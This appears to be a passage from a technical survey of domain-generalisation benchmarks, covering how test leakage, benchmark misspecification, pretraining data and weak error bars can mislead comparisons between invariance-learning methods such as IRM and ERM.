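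These percentages somewhat overstate the problem. Over 10,000 steps, this form of oracle selection can evaluate the model on the test data 100 times in each run, while DomainBed allows one evaluation per setting and forbids early stopping. The highest of 100 noisy scores will exceed the model's true accuracy even if all 100 versions are equally good. Testing the selected models on a second, untouched sample from the test domain would show how much of the gap comes from this noise.

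## Checking that a benchmark can reveal the failure

Researchers learn little from even a fair comparison if the benchmark doesn't penalise the failure that the methods are meant to prevent. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. The model learned to rely on the tube, so it could miss patients who hadn't been treated yet.

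Suppose the researchers then test this model at a second hospital, where most patients with a collapsed lung also have a tube. The model scores well, and a method that taught it to ignore tubes would probably score worse than ordinary training. Before trusting a benchmark, researchers should check whether relying on the spurious feature lowers test accuracy, whether the average score hides the failure, and whether the test domain is really new to the model.

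### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many models on familiar data, which come from the training distribution, and on shifted data, which don't. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data. This held for variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task.

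The relationship is close to a straight line on a *probit* scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 97.7% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts an accuracy to this scale, a collection of models f has the property when some constant a and some small ε satisfy

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)-a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)\big)\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } f.$$

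A positive a means that the two accuracies rise together.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues) points out that this pattern is useful for choosing a model, since the model with the best accuracy on familiar data is likely to be the best on shifted data too. Training-domain validation would then work well. But the pattern is a problem for invariance learning, because a spurious feature should raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on shifted data, so models that use it more should produce a downward-sloping line. Many researchers took the upward slope as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice.

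Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues blame the benchmarks instead in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (TMLR, August 2025; presented at ICLR 2026). They call a benchmark *misspecified* if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test data. Such a benchmark can't show whether a method removes spurious features, because removing them doesn't improve test performance.

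They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), gave a similar condition in words. The correlation between the spurious features and the label has to reverse in the test data, or its signal has to become weak enough relative to the noise.

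### A spurious link that weakens without reversing

Colored MNIST, where shape is right 75% of the time everywhere and colour 85% of the time in the pooled training data, shows how weak is weak enough. Let c be the share of test images on which colour agrees with the label. Suppose a model goes by colour on a random share q of the images and by shape on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$0.75+0.10\,q\ \text{ on familiar data},\qquad 0.75+(c-0.75)\,q\ \text{ at test}.$$

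If models differ only in q, their accuracies lie exactly on a straight line, even without the probit scale. The last column of the table gives the line's slope, the change in test accuracy for each point gained on familiar data.

| Colour agrees with the label at test | Shape only | Colour on half the images | Colour only | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (no shift) | 75% | 80% | 85% | +1 |
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% | +0.5 |
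| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 60% | −1.5 |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% | −2.5 |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% | −6.5 |

When c falls to 80%, the colour-only model loses five points but still beats the shape-only model by five. This benchmark would show accuracy on the line and rank ERM above a perfect invariance method. The two models tie when c is 75%, the accuracy of shape itself. At 60%, colour still points to the right label more often than not, so the link has not reversed, but the colour-only model now scores 15 points below the shape-only model. A benchmark can therefore include a shift in a spurious feature and still favour models that use it.

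The training domains also matter. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth domain to the three usual Colored MNIST domains, where colour agrees with the label on 90%, 80% and 10% of the images. The worst accuracy over the hidden domains stayed far below the median when the new domain was at 70%, but came much closer when it was at 20%. If the 10% domain is hidden and the others are the same size, colour agrees with the label on 80% of the training images in the first case and 63% in the second. Shape is the stronger cue only in the second case, so the test is easy for ERM there, even though the test data are the same.

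### What the correlation can miss

An upward slope doesn't prove that a benchmark is misspecified, because the slope also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose every model classifies 30% of the images by colour and the rest by shape, and the models differ only in how accurately they classify by shape. At c = 10%, a model with 60% shape accuracy scores 67.5% on familiar data and 45% at test. A model with 75% shape accuracy scores 78% and 55.5%. These accuracies fall exactly on an upward-sloping line, yet using colour lowers the two models' test accuracy by 15 and 19.5 points compared with using shape alone.

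The correlation is therefore informative only if the collection includes models that rely on the spurious feature to different degrees. Where experimenters know the feature, they can check more directly by training a reference model that can't use it, such as the greyscale model for Colored MNIST or the oracle predictor in a unit test. If ERM beats this reference at test, using the feature raises scores on the benchmark. In most photographs, nobody knows what the spurious features are, so the correlation across a varied collection of models is a useful warning.

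### Which datasets fail the audit

Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use (Koh and colleagues, 2021). Most still showed accuracy on the line. A later paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 for seven standard test sets, all of which fail. They include the DomainBed datasets PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita, and the WILDS datasets Camelyon17 and Civil Comments.

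Colored MNIST passes when the hidden domain has mostly reversed colours, as the last row of the table shows. The audit also lists a few realistic datasets that pass. Based on these, it recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change correlations without anyone designing the change.

The result of this check applies only to the split tested, not to the whole dataset. Stanford HAI reports that the audit found spurious correlations to be a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments from news sites. But on the split in the later paper, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is 0.98. Researchers should run the check on the exact training and test domains they plan to use.

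The audit suggests one explanation for ERM's strong results on DomainBed. If using every available correlation improves test accuracy, ERM should do well, and a method that discards some correlations should do slightly worse. But this doesn't show that invariance methods would outperform ERM on better benchmarks, because a method can also do worse than ERM by failing to remove the spurious feature.

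### Failures hidden in the average

A test set can contain some examples on which a shortcut works and others on which it fails. If the first group is larger, the average rewards the shortcut. In *Aggregation Hides*, Salaudeen and colleagues look for the second group with a procedure they call OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same familiar data, with different architectures, pretrained weights and hyperparameters.
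2. Record which models classify each shifted test example correctly.
3. Give each test example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy as low as possible.
4. Measure the correlation again on the selected examples, using models that played no part in the selection.

The third step minimises

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{shifted}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2 ,$$

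where s_j is the weight of example j and both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the size of the subset close to a chosen number S, and its λ has nothing to do with IRM's penalty weight. The experimenters repeat the search for many values of S.

They treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. For each test set, the table shows the largest subset they list that has a correlation of −0.3 or below. The last column gives the correlation for an equally large set of the examples that the models misclassified most often.

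| Test set | Size | Correlation on full set | Selected subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.54 |
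| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.19 |

The paper's claim that such subsets sometimes make up over half of the test set is based only on the chest X-ray results. In that experiment, models trained on four collections of X-rays and then classified images from a fifth as normal or abnormal. The result for PACS is much weaker, and the paper suggests that such a small selection may not be informative.

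The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it. It is positive for the subsets from PACS and hospital 5, so the negative correlations there depend on how far apart some models are. The paper concludes that outliers do not change its findings, but its figures support this for only some of the datasets.

Some subsets also make sense to a human. In Terra Incognita, the selected examples include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out include centred bobcats in daylight. One would expect this if the better models had learned to rely on features visible in good light.

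### Whether the selection creates the result

An algorithm that searches for examples with a negative correlation will find some even in pure noise. Among thousands of test images, the better models will by chance misclassify some that the worse models get right. Selecting these images would produce a negative correlation that is not evidence of spurious features.

The fourth step is the main control against this. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose between versions of the selection, and 20% to measure the final correlation. A pattern caused by chance errors in the first group should disappear in the last, but this one remained. They also tried keeping whole architecture families in one group, so that the final models were not close relatives of those used for selection. This changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Random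 subsets of the sizes in the table had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, so a smaller sample alone doesn't produce the effect.

As a comparison, they also selected the test images that differ most from the training images, measured by features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. These images often gave positive correlations, so the examples their own method selects are not simply the most unusual ones.

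These controls are good evidence that the better models really do worse on the selected examples, but they don't show why. Wrong labels could be the reason. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat as a dog, a better model is more likely to answer "cat" and be marked wrong. This would happen with new models too, so holding out models doesn't rule out wrong labels.

The OODSelect paper uses the most misclassified examples to separate spurious features from general difficulty and label noise, arguing that those examples have a correlation near zero. But in the smallest sets, almost every model probably gets every example wrong, which leaves little variation to correlate. In larger sets, the correlation is not always near zero: it is −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified chest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 most misclassified images from hospital 5. On VLCS, the correlations of −0.33 and −0.23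 are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of nearly 0.2. Having experts relabel a sample of the selected examples would be a more direct check. Applying OODSelect to held-out familiar data would also help, because a similar result there couldn't be due to the shift.

The size of a subset can also overstate how many examples the problem affects. Suppose a better model does 10 points worse than a weaker one on 5,000 images and equally well on another 50,000. Over all 55,000 images, it does 0.9 points worse. If other models follow the same pattern, the whole subset has a negative correlation, although the problem affects only one image in eleven. OODSelect searches for large subsets, which favors including such neutral examples. The chest X-ray result therefore doesn't mean that shortcuts harm the diagnosis of 77% of patients.

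A comparison with medical records showed that 39% of the X-rays in the subset had no abnormality, against 38% in the full set, so the method did not simply select one class. The subset differed from the full set in sex, race, the presence of medical devices and some conditions of the lining of the lungs. Researchers could examine these specific groups. A test based on one of them, chosen in advance, would be easier to interpret than one based on a subset chosen for its correlation.

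### Whether the test domain is unseen

A model can also pass a test because it was already trained on similar data. Networks for domain generalisation usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned the test domain's objects and visual style before the invariance method is applied.

Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of training a ResNet-50. *Linear probing* keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only the last layer, while *fine-tuning* trains the whole network. Fine-tuning makes more use of the training domains, so it should do better in the new domain if the model's accuracy there comes mainly from the training domains.

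| Hidden domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| VLCS, Pascal VOC photographs | 77.2% | 73.5% |
| Office-Home, real photographs | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, average of four domains | 67.9% | 65.5% |

Linear probing does as well or better on photographs but much worse on cartoons and sketches. On four of the domains that resemble ImageNet, accuracy rose as the experimenters kept more layers of the network fixed. So a method could improve its score there just by preserving the pretrained features, without finding anything invariant across the training domains.

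To reduce this leakage, Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or using *self-supervised* weights, which come from training on images without their labels. With one such set of weights, MoCo-v2, linear probing on Office-Home scored 43.4% and fine-tuning 57.3%, so linear probing lost its advantage. This is limited evidence of reduced leakage, because self-supervised features may need more adjustment before a single layer can separate the classes. MoCo-v2 also learned from ImageNet photographs, so the network has still seen the style of the photographic test domains.

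They then reran ten algorithms with self-supervised weights, and used two test domains at a time on the two largest of the five datasets. The table shows average accuracy for some of these algorithms, including SWAD, which averages weights, and RSC, which masks the features the network relies on most.

| Method | Labelled pretraining, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, ViT-B |
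|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| RSC | 69.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| MMD | 65.8% | 65.9% | 67.0% |

RSC moves from seventh place to second with both sets of self-supervised weights, and Fishr loses its lead over ERM. SWAD comes first in every column. IRM goes from 2.1 points below ERM to 0.2 points below.

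Other things changed besides pretraining. Most of the older scores come from published tables. For the new runs, Yu and colleagues trained on DomainNet for three times as long as the standard protocol does, and that dataset accounts for two thirds of IRM's original deficit. They also changed MMD's search range because its training loss did not fall with the old one, which could explain its rise from tenth place to fifth on ResNet-50. Many of the changes in rank also reflect tiny differences in accuracy. With ViT-B, only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh.

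When methods started from labelled pretraining, their rankings correlated at 0.26 with their rankings when trained from scratch. With self-supervised pretraining, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.60. This is the paper's best evidence that self-supervised weights give a better test, but it is suggestive at best, because with only ten methods a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

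### Single test domains

The other leak Yu and colleagues measured comes from tuning for one test domain at a time. They split the six domains in each of two datasets, DomainNet and the photograph collection NICO++, into two groups of three, then trained on one group and tested on the other. The leak is the increase in accuracy from using oracle selection instead of training-domain validation.

| Test domains | Leak, one domain at a time | Leak, one choice for all three |
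|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 points | 0.53 points |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 points | 0.04 points |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 points | 0.72 points |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 points | 0.10 points |

Choosing one setting for three domains reduces the leak by 35% to 79%, because a setting that happens to suit one domain is less likely to suit all of them. The leak is much smaller here than on Colored MNIST, but it still matters on photographs, where many published methods differ by less than a point. The reduction also depends on how the domains differ, since a setting that exploits a shortcut would still score well if all three test domains preserved that shortcut.

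### Web-scale training data

ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so sketches are fairly new to a network trained only on it. This isn't true of models trained on images from across the web, which include drawings, paintings and cartoons. To study this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, ICLR 2025) filtered LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, into one set of only natural photographs and another of only renditions such as drawings. They then trained CLIP models on these sets and tested them on styles missing from the training data.

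A significant part of CLIP's usual accuracy on such tests depended on training images in the same style as the test images. The authors conclude that web-scale training gives an illusion of generalising to new domains. A high score can still help someone who needs a model that recognises drawings, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to do so from photographs.

The same problem makes the OODSelect subsets hard to use with such models. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without further training, the two accuracies correlated positively (0.62 to 1.00) on the selected subsets. They warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not trained specifically on the familiar data, so both sets may have been equally new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

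Researchers who can search the pretraining data for test images should look for images in the same styles as well as exact copies, since removing duplicates leaves thousands of other sketches in place. If they can't search the data, they need to test claims about unseen domains on a model with known training data, even if that model is weaker.

### The objection to a few standard tasks

Passing all three checks makes a single benchmark more trustworthy, but the field has measured much of its progress on the same few tasks. Critics can object that test sets are reused, that the range of shifts is narrow, and that rankings depend too much on which tasks are chosen.

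*Repeated use* of a benchmark can produce apparent progress by chance. Yu and colleagues list standard errors on PACS that average about 0.5 points. If twenty equally good methods each had an error of that size, the highest score would typically be about 0.9 points above their true accuracy, and researchers who published only that result would report a gain that doesn't exist. Rerunning the methods with new random seeds doesn't fully solve this, because researchers also adapt their ideas to the same few hidden domains over many years.

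However, the results of Miller and colleagues are some evidence against the strongest form of this worry. Researchers had used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet heavily for years, yet models that did better on them still tended to do better on new variants, so repeated use had not made the scores meaningless. This is reassuring about large differences between models, but less so about the small differences between domain generalisation methods.

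*Narrow shifts* are a more serious problem. According to Dong and colleagues, the NICO++ paper measured how domains differ in their inputs, such as photographs versus sketches, and in the relationship between inputs and labels. Earlier datasets covered only a small part of the possible range. Invariance methods are designed for cases where some of those relationships change, so a dataset whose domains differ mainly in visual style may barely test them.

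Benchmarks in a neighbouring field have had a similar problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) uses 29 datasets to test ten algorithms that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. The algorithms worked on images with synthetic corruptions, which earlier papers had used most often, but did poorly on varied natural shifts, so the standard tests had made them look more general than they were.

*The choice of tasks* can change a method's rank even when every experiment is fair. In the older results that Yu and colleagues compiled, IRM comes third of ten on VLCS and last on PACS and Office-Home. With MoCo-v2 weights, it comes last on VLCS and sixth on PACS. A paper that tested IRM only on VLCS could rank it near the top or last, depending on the pretrained weights. Averaging over many datasets doesn't remove this dependence on tasks, because a single domain can still shift the average, as one from Colored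 MNIST did in DomainBed.

The objection is weaker for SWAD, which has the highest average with all three sets of pretrained weights and, in the older results, leads on each of the five datasets. That consistency is hard to attribute to a lucky choice of tasks, but SWAD improves training in general and does not look for invariant features.

### The case for natural datasets

Researchers who favour natural data can answer that the shifts in WILDS matter because people face them in practice. A hospital that buys a tumour detector wants it to work on its own slides, and the two Camelyon17 test hospitals represent that situation better than digits with reversed colours do. Dong and colleagues also note that large performance gaps remain on WILDS even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks, so success on a synthetic test can't replace a test on natural data.

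On this view, ERM's strength may be real. If a correlation holds in almost every place where people will use the model, a method that discards it loses information that would improve the model's predictions. Some researchers go further and don't count a correlation as spurious if it still helps on average in new domains. In the Colored MNIST example, a user who knew that colour would agree with the label on 80% of future images should prefer the colour-only model to the shape-only one.

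Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a correlation can persist in the world and still harm some people, such as the link between occupation and gender, which can bias recommendation systems. If the same bias is present in the training and test data, a model that relies on it will score well overall while serving some groups badly. This is a good reason to report results for those groups separately, but it doesn't show that ERM is the wrong choice for a user who cares mainly about average accuracy.

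Keeping only benchmarks without accuracy on the line would also introduce a bias. These benchmarks would be selected because higher familiar accuracy does not carry over to them, so researchers couldn't use them to estimate how often ERM fails in practice. A natural collection such as WILDS is better for that, as long as its datasets resemble the places where people will use the models. Selected or artificial shifts are better for testing whether a method removes a particular shortcut.

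The two kinds of evidence can therefore conflict without either being wrong. In the X-ray example, a test on all patients at the second hospital would estimate how often the model is right there. A test on patients without a chest tube would show whether the model can detect a collapsed lung before treatment.

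## Reporting a setup so that others can check it

A test result is hard to interpret unless the reader knows exactly what the experimenters ran. Two papers on linear regression tests show how easily a description can fail to match an experiment. Both contain figures that simple arithmetic shows to be inconsistent. We did this arithmetic ourselves, using only the published text and tables. Both papers also link to public code, which readers can check to settle what was run.

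### Noise that doesn't match the equations

In the first linear unit test, the target is the sum of five intermediate values multiplied by 2/d, which is 0.2 because there are d = 10 features. According to the equations that Aubin and colleagues print, each value has noise of variance σ², which is 0.1, 1.5 and 2 in the three environments.

The oracle predictor can learn everything about the target except the noise, so its error should equal the variance of five independent noise terms after rescaling:

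$$\left(\tfrac{2}{10}\right)^2\times 5\,\sigma^2 = 0.2\,\sigma^2 .$$

The results are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.40, far from the published errors of 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93. The published errors fit if 0.1, 1.5 and 2 are standard deviations and the target is the plain sum.

| Reading of the equations | First environment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviations, rescaled target | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
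| Variances, plain sum | 0.50 | 7.50 | 10.00 |
| Standard deviations, plain sum | 0.05 | 11.25 | 20.00 |
| Published oracle error | 0.05 | 11.27 | 19.93 |

Both changes are needed. Rescaling the target multiplies all three errors by the same number, so it can't change their ratios. The third published error is 1.77 times the second. Standard deviations of 1.5 and 2 give a ratio of 1.78, while variances of 1.5 and 2 would give 1.33.

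The published error bars also fit this reading. With Gaussian noise and 10,000 test examples, a mean squared error has a standard deviation across samples of about 1.4% of its value. That is 0.16 in the second environment and 0.28 in the third, close to the table's ± 0.17 and ± 0.31. The table's figures must be standard deviations over the 50 repetitions, because standard errors would be about seven times smaller.

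The small-margin problem has a similar mismatch. With the printed noise variance of 0.1, the best invariant rule would misclassify 24% of the examples, but Aubin and colleagues call the unavoidable error small and report 0.00 for the oracle. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the error would be 1.3%. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* reports an oracle error of 0.01 from the published code, and *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, which reuses the baseline implementations, also gives 0.1 as a standard deviation. The original 0.00 is still slightly too low, perhaps because the code changed between versions.

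The rule for additional environments in the regression test doesn't seem to match the results either. Aubin and colleagues write that they draw the extra variances uniformly between 0.01 and 10. In the six-environment rerun described earlier, the oracle's average error was 22.21. If the drawn numbers are standard deviations, the average should be about 89 when they are drawn uniformly over that range, and about 23 when each factor of ten in the range is equally likely.

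None of this affects comparisons within a row of the published table, so the finding that IRMv1 came close to the oracle on this problem still holds. The oracle's error doesn't depend on the size of the true weights, so this check can't confirm or refute the printed weight distribution.

The mismatch does matter to anyone who generates new data from the printed equations and compares the results with the published table. On such data, a model that always outputs zero would have an average error of 1.8 in the second environment and 2.4 in the third, so it would appear to beat the published oracle by a factor of six to eight. The noise variance also changes across environments by a factor of 400, instead of the 20 that the equations suggest. Since invariance methods learn by comparing environments, this could change how hard the test is.

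Finding the same equations in a second paper doesn't confirm them. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reprints them in its appendix, including the variances and the rescaling, but its experiments use the published code.

### A probability that no scale can produce

Xiao and Madhyastha drew the true weights from Gaussians centred on zero, with scales of 0.35 and 0.1. They say that at the larger scale, each term of the correct regressor has a 70% chance of lying between 0.5 and 1.5. That would make the setting similar to earlier experiments, in which every true weight was one.

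For a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation s, the probability is Φ(1.5/s) − Φ(0.5/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is small when s is small, because most values are too close to zero, and when s is large, because the values are too spread out. It is largest when s² = 1/ln 3, or s ≈ 0.95.

| Distribution of a term | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | Same range, ignoring the sign |
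|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.35 | 7.7% | 15.3% |
| Centred on 0, variance 0.35 | 19.3% | 38.7% |
| Centred on 0, best possible standard deviation (0.95) | 24.2% | 48.4% |
| Centred on 1, standard deviation 0.35 | 84.7% | 84.7% |

The limit of 24.2% still applies when a term of the regressor is a sum of weights. The target is a sum over several coordinates, so each term adds up the weights from one cause to all of them, and a sum of independent Gaussians centred on zero is also a Gaussian centred on zero. Centring the weights on one doesn't explain the paper's figure either, because it gives 85%. The figure may come from the 68% of a Gaussian that lies within one standard deviation of its mean, but here that range runs from −0.35 to 0.35.

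This error is one more reason to doubt the explanation that IRM succeeded because the true weights were close to one, the value of its dummy classifier. It doesn't cast doubt on the measured result that IRM beat ERM at the larger scale and lost to it at the smaller one.

The paper's text doesn't give the number of coordinates, so the claim about the smaller scale is also hard to check. Xiao and Madhyastha say that at a scale of 0.1, a term has almost no chance of falling between 0.5 and 1.5. This is true of a single weight, but a sum of ten such weights would fall in that range about 6% of the time. The text also doesn't state λ or the number of repetitions, so an independent replication would have to start from the code.

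### Which random choices to repeat

An error bar shows how much a result changes when the experimenters repeat something, so its meaning depends on what they repeat. A typical experiment involves at least three kinds of random choice:

- The data, meaning a fresh sample from the equations or a fresh split into training, validation and test sets.
- The initial weights of the model and the order of the training examples.
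- The hyperparameter settings that a random search happens to try.

Many experimenters change only the random seed for training, which misses the variation between data splits and between hyperparameter searches. Suppose a method's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between data splits, 0.5 between hyperparameter searches and 0.4 between initial weights. An experimenter who trains ten models on one split, with the settings from one search, will report a standard error of 0.4/√10, or about 0.13 points. The true standard error is about 0.79 points, six times as large, because all ten models share the same split and search. Training a hundred models this way would reduce the reported error to 0.04 but leave the true one at 0.78. Three complete repetitions, each with a new split, search and initial weights, would reduce the true error to about 0.51.

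An error bar based on seeds can be zero even when the accuracy is uncertain. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* includes an experiment on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the spurious feature. Training only the last layer of a pretrained CLIP network gave an accuracy of 52.96% on the worst-off group, with a standard deviation of 0.00, presumably because fitting one layer to the same features led to nearly the same solution every time. But the smallest training group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 photographs, and a different 56 could produce a different classifier. The test photographs are also a sample. If the worst-off group had 600 test images, the standard error from sampling them would be about two percentage points.

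Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that researchers can ignore the randomness of model selection when comparing the best result of each method, but not when checking whether one method beat another through a lucky random search. They therefore repeated their whole study instead of only changing the training seeds.

Even when researchers repeat a whole experiment, they usually keep the same test domains. On PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM beat the best earlier method by an average of 1.3 points: +5.1 on art paintings, −1.4 on cartoons, +1.0 on photographs and +0.5 on sketches. Treating these four styles as a sample of possible styles gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for that average. The lead on art paintings may be real, but four domains are too few to show that this ERM would also lead on a fifth.

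### When a small lead means nothing

In the same study, under training-domain validation, CORAL scored 86.0 ± 0.2 on PACS and ERM scored 85.7 ± 0.5, where the second number is a standard error. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.2^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.54 .$$

CORAL's lead of 0.3 points is therefore only about half a standard error. But we can't conclude that the methods are equal. With three repetitions each, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −1.6 to +2.2 points, so either method could be better by an amount that matters in this field.

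A standard error based on three repetitions can easily be half or one and a half times the true value. In the same table, IRM's score on VLCS has an error of ± 0.0, which doesn't mean that the score is exact. If the true standard error were 0.4 points, three repetitions would produce an estimate that rounds to 0.0 about 1.6% of the time. The table has 45 entries for photographs and drawings, so one such entry is not surprising.

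More repetitions would help, but they take a lot of compute. If the variation between repetitions stayed the same, a difference of 0.3 points would reach two standard errors after about 39 repetitions. With 20 hyperparameter settings and four hidden domains, that means training 6,240 networks to compare two methods on one dataset. An improvement that takes less compute is to give both methods the same data split in each repetition and report the differences between their results. An unusually easy split then helps both methods, so much of its effect cancels.

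Comparing more methods increases the chance that one of them looks good by luck. Suppose nine methods are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.5 points. The highest of nine independent standard normal values is 1.485 on average, so the best method will score about 0.74 points above the common mean on average, and the worst about 0.74 below it. A paper could then report a gap of about 1.5 points between the best and worst methods that is due entirely to chance.

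The actual PACS results are close to this. Under training-domain validation, the nine methods score between 82.8% and 86.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. Their standard errors range from 0.2 to 1.5 and have a root mean square of 0.80. If every method had a standard error of 0.80, nine equally good methods would show a standard deviation of at least 0.93 about one time in five. The PACS ranking alone is therefore weak evidence that any of the nine is better than the others.

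Some differences are far too large to be explained by random variation between runs. On DomainNet, ERM scored 41.2 ± 0.2 and Group DRO 33.7 ± 0.2, a difference of more than 25 standard errors. More repetitions won't change such a result, so researchers should ask whether the comparison was fair.

Researchers can also use a stricter threshold when they compare several methods with ERM. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Dividing the 5% by eight raises the required difference from about 2.0 to 2.7 standard errors, assuming enough repetitions for the normal approximation. They can instead pick the winner from one set of runs and measure its lead in new ones, which removes the bias from choosing the highest score.

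### A checklist with reasons

Author checklists already cover part of what a reader needs. In the checklist completed in 2021 for *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck*, the authors answered yes to the questions about code, data splits, hyperparameters and how they chose them, error bars and computing resources. But the paper reprints equations that don't match the unit-test results, and yes-or-no questions can't catch this kind of error. For invariance-learning tests, a paper should give the following details.

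1. **Generating equations and scales.** State whether each noise level is a variance or a standard deviation, give the size of the true weights, and print the oracle's expected error next to the measured one. That one comparison would have revealed the mismatch in the first unit test.

2. **Environments.** Give their number, their sizes, the settings of each and the rule for drawing new ones, and say whether they share examples. In the usual version of Rotated MNIST, every domain contains the same 1,000 digits at a different angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this a leak of test data and give each domain its own digits. It also helps to measure how different the environments are. Napoli and Borin trained a classifier to tell pairs of domains apart, using a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1. Pairs that differed only in the phone's position on the body averaged 0.91, while pairs from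 different datasets with the phone in a similar position averaged 0.78. This measures differences in the inputs, so an invariance test should also report how the link between the spurious feature and the label changes.

3. **Range and schedule of λ.** Give the values tried, the value chosen, and when and how the penalty switches on. Aubin and colleagues refer readers to their code for the search ranges, so the paper alone is not enough to repeat the search. The author of an informal replication of IRM expected the penalty to grow gradually. Only the code that Arjovsky and colleagues had released made it clear that the penalty jumps to its full value after a few iterations.

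4. **Batch size.** Report it together with the number of updates, because some penalties need large batches. IGA compares gradients between environments, and in small batches, random variation in each gradient can look like a difference between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi disclose that they could not train a good invariant predictor with small batches, which kept them from using larger datasets. Anyone planning to use IGA on photographs needs to know this.

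5. **Architecture.** Describe the network and name the layer to which any penalty applies, because moving a penalty to another layer changes the method. In one experiment with coloured digits, the information-bottleneck penalty acts on a layer with 256 units, and a reader couldn't guess this from the formula.

6. **Pretraining.** Name the exact weights and the data behind them, since they can reverse a ranking. On Waterbirds, ISR-Cov beat ISR-Mean by 82.5% to 76.1% on the worst-off group when both used features from an ERM-trained ResNet-50. With features from a CLIP network, ISR-Mean won by 71.8% to 55.8%. The architecture changed along with the pretraining, so a reader needs both details even to see that there are two possible explanations.

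7. **Selection rule.** Say which data the rule uses, which labels it needs and how often it may look at the test domain. In the ResNet-50 experiments on Waterbirds, training stopped at the point with the best validation accuracy on the worst-off group. A user who doesn't know which group each validation image belongs to can't apply this rule.

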